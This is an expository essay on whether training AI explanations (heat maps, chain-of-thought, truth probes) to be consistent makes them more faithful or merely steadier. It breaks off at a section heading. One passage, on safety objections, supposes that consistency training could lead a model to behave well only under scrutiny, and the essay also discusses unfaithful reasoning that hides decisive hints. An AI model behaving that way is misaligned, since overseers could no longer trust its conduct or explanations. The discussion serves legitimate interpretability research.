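# Do consistency constraints on explanations improve faithfulness or only stability?

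## What faithful and consistent explanations are

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of why the model produced it. It may be a picture that marks the parts of an image that mattered, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, or a readout from the model's internal activations. These explanations often change when nothing relevant in the input has changed. One remedy is to train for consistency by adding a penalty whenever the explanations of related inputs disagree. This makes explanations steadier, more or less by design, but does not necessarily bring them closer to what drove the model. A medical example shows how far a steady explanation can be from what drove the model.

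In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospitals. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of each image, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so sorting scans by hospital alone gave an area under the curve of 0.861. This is the chance that a random positive scan ranks above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. The researchers then resampled the data so that nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai. A network trained on that sample scored 0.899 on new scans from the same two hospitals but only 0.641 on scans from a third.

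Suppose the classifier's output depends entirely on the token, but the heat map beside its answer marks the lungs. If we flip the scan or shift it ten pixels to the left, the marked area moves with the lungs. The map is perfectly stable, but it is unfaithful because painting over the lungs would not change the answer, while painting over the token would.

This last step is invented. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a real test, training models on hand X-rays to depend on a hospital tag. The heat maps did mark the tag when it was in the picture, but they also tended to mark it for models that did not use it. Still, a map like the invented one is easy to make, because a program could outline the lungs without using the classifier at all. Some published methods are close to doing this. *SAM* (Bansal,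 Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), a study of how sensitive heat maps are to their settings, cites earlier findings that certain methods behave like edge detectors and draw similar maps even after the classifier's weights are randomized.

### Three kinds of explanation and their "true reasons"

The heat map in the example is a saliency map, which scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. Grad-CAM, a common method for image classifiers, takes the feature maps of a late layer in the network, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. For a saliency map, the model's true reasons are the parts of the input that the output depends on, and finding them requires changing parts of the input and checking the effect on the output. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave,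 Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that their saliency maps often highlighted the markers that show left and right on an X-ray, so they swapped markers between COVID-positive and COVID-negative scans. A marker typical of positive scans raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The swaps also moved the output more than swaps of random patches of the same size, which was stronger evidence than the maps that the networks used the markers.

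A chain-of-thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether it matches the model's actual reasoning, by which they mean "its process for answering the question". That process is a computation spread over many layers, and the text is far shorter, so any chain-of-thought leaves something out. Researchers disagree about how much it may omit and still be faithful. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions and counted a chain-of-thought as faithful if it acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The share counted as faithful ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a chain-of-thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without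 being untrue. When they drew 16 samples per question from a small Gemma model, close to 90% of questions yielded at least one chain-of-thought that mentioned a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata, which suggests that incompleteness explains only some of the failures to mention a hint.

For Young, the true reasons are the factors that changed the answer, and the text has to name them. Zaman and Srivastava focus on the steps that produced the answer, which a text can report correctly without being complete. The difference matters less if faithfulness comes in degrees. A chain-of-thought that omits a decisive cue can still be partly faithful, but it leaves out what a reader would most want to know.

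A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's internal activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that a probe may find information the model never uses. For a probe, the true reasons are the directions in activation space that the model does use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, define a probe as intervention-faithful to the extent that moving the activations along its direction changes the output as the property's new value predicts.

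Emneby and colleagues tried this on the language model Llama-2-7B, with people's birth years as the property. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the years more closely than a ridge probe, which penalizes large weights (mean squared errors of 0.067 and 0.251 on a standardized scale). They then took each probe's component from one person's activations, put it into another's, and checked whether the predicted decade moved to match. With the least-squares probe the error was 13.7, exactly what it would have been with no intervention. The ridge probe cut it to 7.1. The reason lies in a short formula. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

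$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the birth year, σ² its variance, n the number of samples and λ the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, a direction that barely varies can get a huge weight from a trace of chance correlation.

Probes for truth show a similar gap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B into separate features. Of the 100 features most aligned with a truth probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Removing features in both groups flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing an equal number found only in the probe group flipped 6%.

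### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reports what drove the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it should be treated as a matter of degree, because every explanation approximates the model and so loses information. Researchers disagree about how to measure it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that the usual tests for written explanations check only whether a model's outputs agree with one another.

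Reliance is the causal dependence of a model's output on a feature, regardless of what any explanation shows. Adebayo and colleagues measure it with a "spurious score", which does not use heat maps. They start with untagged images that the model does not assign to the class that carried the tag in training. They then add the tag and calculate the share of images that switch to that class. They count a model as dependent on the tag if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if its score is below 0.1 for every signal tested.

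Stability is how little an explanation changes across inputs that someone treats as equivalent. What "changes" means depends on the explanation, and two terms from geometry make this exact. Write f for the model, x for an input and g for a transformation such as a shift. The model is invariant if its output stays the same:

$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

An explanation e is equivariant if it changes in step with the input, where g′ is the matching change to the explanation:

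$$e(g(x)) = g'(e(x))$$

*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) illustrates invariance and equivariance with a heartbeat recording shifted in time. If the shift doesn't change the classifier's answer, a list of the training examples that most influenced that answer should stay the same, while a saliency map should move with the signal.

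Explanations can also vary when the input stays the same. Bansal and colleagues found that rerunning LIME, a popular explanation method, on the same image and classifier could produce a different map when only the random seed changed. The consistency constraints discussed here compare explanations across inputs, so they do not necessarily reduce this variation.

Localization measures how much a saliency map overlaps the region that people marked as relevant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked whether the peak of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. For a convolutional network, the peak fell inside for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by other radiologists. A low score can mean that the map is bad, or that it accurately shows a model relying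 on something outside the marked region. For the pneumonia classifier that depends on the token, a faithful map would always miss the lungs. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, therefore want researchers to report consistency under transformation, localization and faithfulness as three separate results.

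Faithfulness also differs from the correctness of the answer. Young notes that about 6.7% of the reference answers in MMLU, a standard question set, are wrong. Those errors distort any measure of accuracy, but they don't affect whether a model acknowledged a hint. A model can also give a sound argument for the right answer without having used that argument to reach it, a point that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) draws from an earlier definition by Camburu.

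Finally, plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the more plausible explanations accompany the right answers, but every highlight would be unfaithful. They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. In practice, plausibility may not even help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly heat maps concentrated on the chest, and used this to separate a convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false alarms. On scans from the hospital that supplied the training data, the measure scored 0.484, no better than chance (0.5). On scans from Vietnam it scored 0.618, still below the 0.685 achieved using the model's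 own confidence.

### The general form of a consistency constraint

Most of the training methods in this area fit one template. The training loss is the ordinary loss on the task plus a weighted penalty for disagreement:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x,g}\big[\, d\big(e(g(x)),\; g'(e(x))\big) \,\big]$$

The penalty is the distance d between the explanation of the transformed input and the transformed explanation of the original input, averaged over inputs and transformations. The weight λ (unrelated to the ridge penalty above) sets how much consistency counts relative to task performance. For a saliency map, g and g′ might both be a horizontal flip. For a truth probe, g turns a statement into its negation and g′ turns a probability p into 1 − p. For a chain of thought, g might insert an irrelevant hint into the input, and g′ would leave the chain of thought unchanged.

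The penalty compares one explanation with another, without checking either against what drove the output. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training language models for self-consistency, points out that the task loss rules out trivial solutions. A model that gave the same reply to every prompt would be perfectly consistent but useless. However, the task loss normally scores only the answer. If a separate program produces the heat maps, it could return a blank map for every image without increasing the penalty or the task loss.

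The formula also leaves four choices open, and much of the disagreement about consistency comes down to them.

The effect of a consistency constraint depends partly on which inputs count as related. Every shifted copy of the hospital scan still contains the token, so comparing them cannot expose the false map. If the training set also paired each scan with a copy that had the token painted out, a radiologist would call the two equivalent, but the classifier's output would differ between them. A faithful map should then differ too, and the constraint would penalize that difference. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid this problem by considering only models whose output is invariant, but training seldom guarantees invariance. In Akter and colleagues' brain-scan experiment, the transformations included random crops as small as 8% of the image, and they concede that some crops may have cut out relevant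 anatomy.

Consistency constraints also differ in what must agree, which can be heat maps, internal activations, written reasoning or simply final answers. Pres and colleagues discuss a constraint on final answers that addresses flattery, where a model's answer drifts towards the user's stated opinion. It requires equivalent answers to prompts that differ only in that opinion. The constraint doesn't apply directly to explanations, so any improvement in them would be a side effect.

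The choice of distance measure determines which differences between explanations the training penalizes. Crabbé and van der Schaar compare numerical explanations by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size, and categorical ones by the share of matching entries. For text, Pres and colleagues allow a score of 0 if the outputs stand in the required relation and −1 if they do not. Two heat maps can look alike but differ considerably pixel by pixel, as Bansal and colleagues found with a smoothing method called SmoothGrad.

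The most consequential choice is what the procedure may change. It can leave the model alone and alter the explanation method, as Crabbé and van der Schaar do when they average explanations over many transformed copies of an input. It can alter the model's weights, as in the training that Akter and colleagues examined. With language models, it can also work on the written text, and Pres and colleagues distinguish training that fits a model's self-description to its behaviour from training that fits the behaviour to the description. For the pneumonia classifier, averaging could at best make the map more stable, and the output would still depend on the token. Retraining the weights might produce a classifier that does use the lungs, in which case the old map, previously false, would become true even though it hadn't changed.

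## The case that consistency makes explanations more faithful

Some models are symmetric by design. Crabbé and van der Schaar built a network for heartbeat recordings whose output cannot change when a recording is shifted in time, with the end wrapping round to the start. If a saliency map marks the heartbeat's spike in the original recording but a flat stretch in a shifted copy, at least one map is wrong.

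This symmetry argument is the best reason to expect that consistency and faithfulness go together. It requires knowing only one thing that the model ignores, without having to decide what the map should highlight. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the property robustness, but they want it for the sake of faithfulness, since an explanation that breaks the model's symmetry misrepresents how the model behaves.

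The symmetry has to hold for every input, and it isn't enough for two inputs to share an output. Take a toy model that multiplies two numbers, f = x₁x₂. The inputs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6, but a small increase in the first number changes the output twice as much at (1, 6) as at (2, 3), so their explanations should differ. Swapping the two numbers, by contrast, never changes the product, so every point near (2, 3) has a counterpart near (3, 2) with the same output.

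### Why gradients follow the symmetry

The gradient records how fast the output changes as each input changes, and it is the simplest saliency map. Let g be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a transformation that preserves lengths and angles, such as a flip or a reordering. Suppose that f(gx) = f(x) for every x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives, by the chain rule,

$$g^{\top}\,\nabla f(gx) = \nabla f(x)$$

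where ∇f(gx) is the gradient of f at the point gx. For an orthogonal matrix, g times its transpose is the identity, so multiplying both sides by g gives

$$\nabla f(gx) = g\,\nabla f(x)$$

Transforming the input transforms the gradient in the same way. In the toy model, the gradient at (x₁, x₂) is (x₂, x₁), so swapping the entries of the input (2, 3) also swaps the entries of the gradient, from (3, 2) to (2, 3).

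Many popular methods also need a baseline input that stands for "nothing there", and this baseline can break the symmetry. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each entry by the difference between that feature's input and baseline values. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the toy model's output of 6 splits into 3 and 3 for either order of the numbers. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the scores are (1.5, 4.5) for the input (2, 3) and (2, 4) for the input (3, 2), so the number 3 scores 4.5 when it comes second and 2 when it comes first. The model gives the same output for either order, so this difference comes entirely from the baseline.

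### Scoring explanation methods

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how far a method respects a model's symmetries with two scores. Let G be the set of transformations that leave the output unchanged, |G| their number and s a measure of similarity between explanations. For an explanation e of an input x,

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} s\big[e(gx),\,e(x)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e,x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} s\big[e(gx),\,g'(e(x))\big]$$

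A score of 1 means that the explanation behaves exactly as the symmetry requires. Some sets of transformations are too large to test in full, such as all the orders in which a program could list 1,000 points in space. In those cases, the score was estimated from 50 sampled transformations per input.

The right score depends on the type of explanation. Equiv suits saliency maps. Inv suits lists of influential training examples and concept-based explanations, which record whether the model's activations contain a concept that people have named. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved when each type is certain to respect the symmetry of a perfectly invariant model:

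| Type of explanation | What it should do | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency from gradients along a path from a baseline | Move with the input | The transformation only rearranges the features and leaves the baseline unchanged |
| Saliency from replacing features with baseline values | Move with the input | Same conditions |
| Influential training examples, found through the training loss | Stay the same | Always |
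| Influential training examples, found by comparing activations | Stay the same | The activations are themselves invariant |
| Concepts detected in the activations | Stay the same | The activations are themselves invariant |

They then tested a dozen methods on models of heartbeats, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, film reviews and images, and the results matched the proofs. Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, two saliency methods with random baselines, failed repeatedly. In a few selected failures on pictures of clothes, the similarity between Gradient Shap's maps ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, although the model's output barely changed. Methods that find influential examples through the loss were consistently invariant. The invariance of methods that compare activations depended on the layer. One such method scored 0.98 on a late layer of a nearly invariant image network and 0.64 on an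 early one.

This argument applies only when the symmetry holds in the part of the model that the explanation describes. A model's output can stay the same when an image is rotated even though its inner activations change, and an explanation of those activations should then change too. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions in the hope that people can interpret each one. If the original and rotated images produce the same activations, one breakdown explains both, but otherwise an autoencoder that is faithful to the model needs different directions for the same object at different angles.

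### Models that are almost symmetric

Most models are not exactly symmetric, even when training has made them nearly so. Crabbé and van der Schaar studied image networks with a strong built-in bias towards ignoring rotations and reflections. They tracked one during training and found that its output stayed almost invariant throughout, while the equivariance of its gradient collapsed. Networks that had learned to tolerate shifts from randomly shifted training data were also almost invariant, yet their saliency maps broke the symmetry by a wide margin. They therefore advise users not to assume that a method which is robust for an invariant model will be robust for a nearly invariant one.

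A small change to the toy model shows how this can happen. Add a fast, tiny ripple in the first number:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2 + 0.01\,\sin(1000\,x_1)$$

The ripple is at most 0.01 in size, so swapping the numbers changes the output by at most 0.02. But its slope is 10 cos(1000x₁), so it can change the first entry of the gradient by as much as 10. The outputs at (2, 3) and (3, 2) are 6.009 and 6.002, and the gradients are about (−0.67, 2) and (−7.76, 3). If we swap the entries of the first gradient to line it up with the second, their cosine similarity is −0.999, so the two maps point in almost exactly opposite directions.

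Both gradients are correct, because each gives the model's true slope at its point and those slopes differ. This counts against Crabbé and van der Schaar's claim, made when discussing the limits of their scores, that a faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model should keep a high score. A gradient can be faithful to such a model and still score low. A low score may therefore mean that the method is poor, or that the model has fine-grained sensitivities that hardly show in its output.

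Methods that replace whole features are safer because they compare outputs rather than slopes. If a transformation that only rearranges the features never changes the output by more than ε, and the baseline is symmetric, each feature's score can change by at most 2ε. This bound may not help much for images, where replacing a single pixel may change the output by less than 2ε.

Averaging can always restore the symmetry, but the result may no longer be faithful to the original model. In the toy model, swapping the entries of the gradient at (3, 2) and averaging the result with the gradient at (2, 3) gives about (1.16, −2.88). Doing the same from the other side gives the same numbers in the other order, so the averaged map is perfectly equivariant. However, it is the exact gradient of a different function, the average of f over both orders of its inputs, so it faithfully explains that function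 rather than f. Crabbé and van der Schaar say that enforcing invariance makes sense only if the model is itself invariant, and they prefer methods that don't need this repair. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, has a related filter, which suppresses the parts of a map that don't move with the image under small transformations. The filter is based on the observation that vision models usually give approximately the same prediction after such changes. Because this invariance is only approximate, the suppressed parts could be either noise or real sensitivities of the model.

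### From a check to a training target

If the model itself is inconsistent, one response is to retrain it. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a classifier that gives the same answer when an image is flipped but relies on different evidence, perhaps the road instead of the motorcycle. A faithful explanation map would reveal this change, so penalizing the mismatch between the two images' maps should push the model towards using the same evidence both times.

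They add the condition that the map must be faithful before training starts. Otherwise the two maps can agree after training while the evidence behind them still differs. They therefore avoid heat maps made from gradients. They divide each image into 16 regions and search for a small set that preserves the prediction when shown alone and weakens it when removed. They then train the model so that the same search on a transformed image would pick the matching regions in the same order.

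On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a standard image collection, this raised the stability score of a vision transformer from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.3%. Scores on two tests of faithfulness also improved. Insertion reveals the top-ranked regions first and measures how quickly the model's confidence returns. Its score rose from 0.45 to 0.68. Deletion removes those regions first, so a lower score is better, and the score fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Two earlier methods that align gradient-based maps left stability unchanged or slightly lower, and made Insertion scores worse.

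This is encouraging, but part of the gain was close to guaranteed because Jiao and colleagues' training loss rewards the model for recognizing a transformed image from the selected regions alone, which is nearly what Insertion measures. At a stability of 0.27, most of the inconsistency also remains.

### The argument from structure

Consistency can also help find an explanation in the first place. Truth follows logical rules that few other features are likely to follow. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, where they trained probes to give opposite answers for a statement and its negation, without using labels for which statements were true.

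Satisfying a consistency rule is stronger evidence that a probe tracks truth when fewer of the other probes satisfy it. Suppose one candidate probe in ten tracks truth, and every such probe satisfies the rule. If 10% of the other candidates also satisfy it, a probe that passes has a 53% chance of tracking truth. If 90% of them do, the chance is 11%, barely above the 10% before the test. More rules help, provided that a false candidate that passes one is not likely to pass the rest.

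Pres and colleagues build a general programme on the same idea. Ordinary training scores a language model's answers one at a time. That can produce consistent behaviour, but only if the process that generates the data is regular, the model is flexible enough and the data cover enough cases. They think the supply of easily obtained data is close to running out, while flattery and contradictions persist. Machine learning has long exploited structure by building symmetries into networks or adding transformed copies of the data, and they propose to enforce it on the model's answers directly. Their objective follows the general template for consistency constraints, but maximizes a score instead of minimizing a penalty:

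$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n},\,y_{1:n})\big]$$

$$\phi(x_{1:n},y_{1:n}) = \mathbf{1}\big[R(x_{1:n}) \Rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\big] - 1$$

θ stands for the model's weights, 𝓛 is the ordinary training objective, x₁ to xₙ are related inputs and y₁ to yₙ are the model's answers. If relation R holds between the inputs, relation S should hold between the answers. As before, φ is −1 when related inputs get inconsistent answers and 0 otherwise. The constraint can also be strict, for example by discarding inconsistent answers when the model is in use. A third option, the most common in earlier work, is to have the model generate answers and fine-tune it on the consistent ones.

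In the invariance cases, S requires equivalent answers. R might link two paraphrases of a question, or the same question from users of different backgrounds. In the equivariance cases, S requires answers to change in step with the inputs. Pres and colleagues' rule is that if two statements contradict each other, the model's answers about them must too. They give the example of a model that has just learned the "fact" that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. If it calls that statement true, it should reject the conflicting statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period.

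As written, the rule is too strong, because two conflicting statements can both be false, as they are here. Japan has had several emperors since Meiji, and historians usually place the Meiji era after the end of feudal rule. The rule would penalize a model that correctly rejected both statements. It is sound for a statement and its exact negation, because one of the two must be true. The value of a constraint therefore depends on getting R and S right.

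Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that their framework only shifts the difficulty to writing consistency rules. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than producing the right answer, and that language models can do the judging. This is plausible for contradictions between answers but less convincing for explanations, which can agree without being faithful.

Training only for consistency could also make a model too cautious to be useful, so they would keep the ordinary objective, or apply consistency late in training and limit how far the model may drift. They concede that rigid consistency might make the model less capable, and leave open by how much. They also address the objection that hand-built structure has tended to lose out to larger models with more data. They expect to keep the advantages of scale because their constraints apply to the model's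 behaviour and don't restrict its architecture.

The hardest objections concern safety. If people judge consistency by reading explanations, training may favour whatever sounds persuasive, and pressure to be consistent everywhere might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself and use it to behave well only under scrutiny. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty". They argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as the constraints cover more situations, and that a model trained to explain itself faithfully might simply report a deceptive aim. The second argument assumes the faithfulness that the training is supposed to produce. Their programme includes objectives that compare a model's descriptions of itself with its behaviour on changed inputs, which tests faithfulness more directly than comparing one explanation with another.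 But they argue for a research direction and report no new experiments, so they do not measure whether explanations improve.

### A necessary condition

The symmetry argument shows that if a transformation leaves the relevant behaviour of the model exactly unchanged, and an explanation depends only on that behaviour, then the explanation must respect the transformation. An explanation that doesn't respect it depends on something outside the model, such as an arbitrary baseline. But an explanation can respect the transformation without being faithful. The invented heat map that always outlines the lungs moves perfectly with the scan, whatever the classifier is using.

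*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes a stricter requirement, called "inference equivariance". A person who translates the input into their own concepts and reasons from there must reach the same result as someone who runs the model and translates its output. This ties the explanation to what the model does. Requiring it for every possible input would expose the lung map as unfaithful, because painting out the token would change the model's answer but not the radiologist's. In practice, people can check only a sample of inputs, and a sample in which the token always accompanies the disease would not reveal this mismatch.

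The symmetry must also hold for the model, whether or not an expert would expect it. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, studied a network that takes as input a molecule's atoms and how they connect, but not the types of bond between them. Chemists draw the two oxygen atoms of a nitro group with different bonds, but the network does not distinguish them. Exchanging them left its output unchanged in all 188 molecules of a standard set, so a faithful gradient map has to score them equally.

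In some of those molecules, two whole nitro groups are interchangeable, and a perfect stability score means very little. Integrated Gradients gave both groups equal credit in all 25 such molecules. But chemists usually see only the highest-scoring connections, and when Xu and colleagues kept the top ten, 6 of the 25 explanations showed one group and left out the other. The opposite choice worked equally well for the model every time. Across their wider test of such ties, the stability score between runs was 1 when ties were always broken the same way and 0.80 when the choice among equivalent options was random. The higher score came from the order in which the software stored the connections.

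## The case that consistency adds only stability

An explanation can be perfectly stable and contain no information about the model. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*, make this precise with two measures. Write Φ(f, x) for the scores that an explanation method gives to the features of input x under model f. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in those scores when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

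$$\mathrm{SENS}(\Phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\;\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

A constant explanation, which gives the same scores for every input, has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible value. An explanation can therefore be optimal by this measure while ignoring both the input and the model.

Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the model's behaviour. It takes a change I to the input, uses the scores to predict how far the output will move, and squares the gap between the predicted and actual movement. It then averages over many such changes:

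$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

A blank map predicts that the output never moves, so its infidelity is as large as the output's own squared movements.

The constant explanation is only the simplest of many that satisfy a consistency constraint. Suppose a model ignores horizontal flips and relies on one region of each image, and an explanation names one region out of 16. There are 256 ways to label an image and its flipped copy. Only 16 of these are consistent, and 15 of those are false. For 1,000 such pairs, there are 16¹⁰⁰⁰ consistent sets of labels, and only one is right. This count doesn't give the odds that a real method is wrong, because real methods start from the model's gradients or outputs, not from random labels. But it does mean that something other than the constraint has to pick out the true explanation. Theorems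 about truth probes establish a similar result for arbitrary features.

### When smoothing lowers both measures

Yeh and colleagues accept that a constant explanation is useless, and add that some explanations should be sensitive because the model is. But they argue that the right amount of smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity.

One of their examples is a function of two features that matter equally over large changes in the input, but only one at a time over small changes. At the input (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), as if the second feature were irrelevant. Raising that feature to 15.9 increases the output to 18, but the gradient predicts no change, for a squared error of 4. At the nearby point (20, 12.1), the gradient is (0, 1). Averaging the gradient over a wide neighbourhood gives about (0.5, 0.5) at both points, which is steadier and predicts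 the increase of 2. However, the averaged gradient is worse for tiny changes. Raising the second feature from 11.9 to 11.95 leaves the output at 16, as the original gradient predicts.

They prove a general bound. Let Φₖ be the explanation averaged over nearby inputs z with weights k(x, z). Then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k,f,x)\;\le\;\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

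C₁ is small when the model's response to changes varies little across the neighbourhood compared with the errors of the nearby explanations. C₂ is small when those errors have opposite signs and cancel. The bound guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood's average infidelity only if the fraction in front is below 1. With C₁ at 0.01, for example, C₂ must be below 0.8. The bound also holds only if C₁ is below 1/4, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. The printed theorem allows values up to 1/√2, which is too loose.

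In the experiments, smoothing often lowered both max-sensitivity and infidelity, but the two did not always move together. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For Guided Backpropagation, another gradient method, smoothing cut max-sensitivity on ImageNet photographs from 1.09 to 0.41 but left infidelity at 0.15. The least stable method on ImageNet, with a max-sensitivity of 1.33, also had the lowest infidelity, 0.04, although Yeh and colleagues had designed it to minimize infidelity. When they widened the smoothing radius on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose.

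They also tested whether people could use the explanations. Each image showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and they trained one model to rely on the animal and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people saw the explanations and guessed which half the model used. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but the share of correct guesses rose only from 47% to 50%, the rate expected by chance. With an explanation built to minimize infidelity for these two halves, 88% of guesses were correct. The test was small, and infidelity is not the only measure of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

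### What forced agreement does to the error

A standard piece of statistics explains why smoothing helps in some cases and not in others. Suppose a feature has the same true importance t on n related inputs, and an explanation method reports e₁ to eₙ, with mean ē. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i-t)^2=(\bar e-t)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2$$

The first term is the error the reports share, and the second is their scatter around their mean. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, use this formula to argue for averaging different methods' maps of the same image. The formula applies equally to one method's reports on related inputs. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

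| Case | True importance | Reported importance | Squared error before | Squared error after agreement at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error | 0.2 on all four inputs | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Only scatter | 0.2 on all four inputs | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Reasons that differ | 0.2 on one input, 0.8 on its pair | 0.2, 0.8 | 0 | 0.09 |

Forcing the reports to agree removes all the error if they centre on the true value, but if they centre on 0.7, it removes only the scatter of 0.02 and leaves the shared error of 0.25. If the model weighs the feature differently on the two inputs, forcing agreement at 0.5 makes two correct reports wrong.

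Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell whether their error is shared, because the scatter is 0.02 when nearly all of the error is shared and 0.025 when none of it is. A consistency penalty also doesn't require the reports to agree at their mean. If the four reports that centre on 0.7 all moved to 0.9, the penalty would be zero and the squared error would rise from 0.27 to 0.49.

If the true importance can vary between inputs, agreement at the mean reduces the squared error by

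$$\mathrm{Var}(e)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,t)$$

Agreement therefore helps only if the variance of the reports is more than twice their covariance with the truth. In the case where the reasons differ, both quantities are 0.09, so the variance minus twice the covariance is −0.09 and agreement doesn't help. Researchers can always calculate the variance, but to calculate the covariance they need to know the true importance, which the explanation was supposed to provide.

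The constants in Yeh and colleagues' bound distinguish the same cases. If we treat each table row as a neighbourhood with equal weights, C₁ is 0 for both the mostly shared error and pure scatter, while C₂ is 0.93 for the mostly shared error and 0 for pure scatter. Where the reasons differ, C₁ is 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Some of the error in real explanations is clearly scatter. Rieger and Hansen averaged the maps of several gradient-based methods and tested them by removing the highest-scoring parts of the image. On one large network, ResNet101, the average scored 81.1, against 77.8 for the best single method. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) derives a more general version of the result, in which the gain from averaging depends on how much the explanations disagree, so averaging doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

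Shared error is harder to detect, but two studies found signs of it. Rieger and Hansen included an edge detector as a baseline. Its maps are steady and move with the image, and it scored higher than LIME even though it doesn't use the network at all. Bansal and colleagues found a related problem with smoothing. When they increased the number of noisy copies that SmoothGrad averages for an ordinary image network, the maps became up to about 1.4 times more similar to the raw gradient maps of a different network trained to resist small changes to pixels. Some of this resemblance may be real, since both networks classified all the test images correctly. But a user who compared only the smoothed maps could easily conclude that the networks work more alike than they do.

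Language models' explanations of their own answers also seem to contain a lot of systematic error. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports how well other models could predict a model's answers to altered questions from these explanations. A predictor that knew the model's most common answer to each question would have done considerably better. Most of the wrong predictions were therefore not caused by inconsistent answers, and making the model's answers more consistent would not have corrected them.

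### When the reasons really differ

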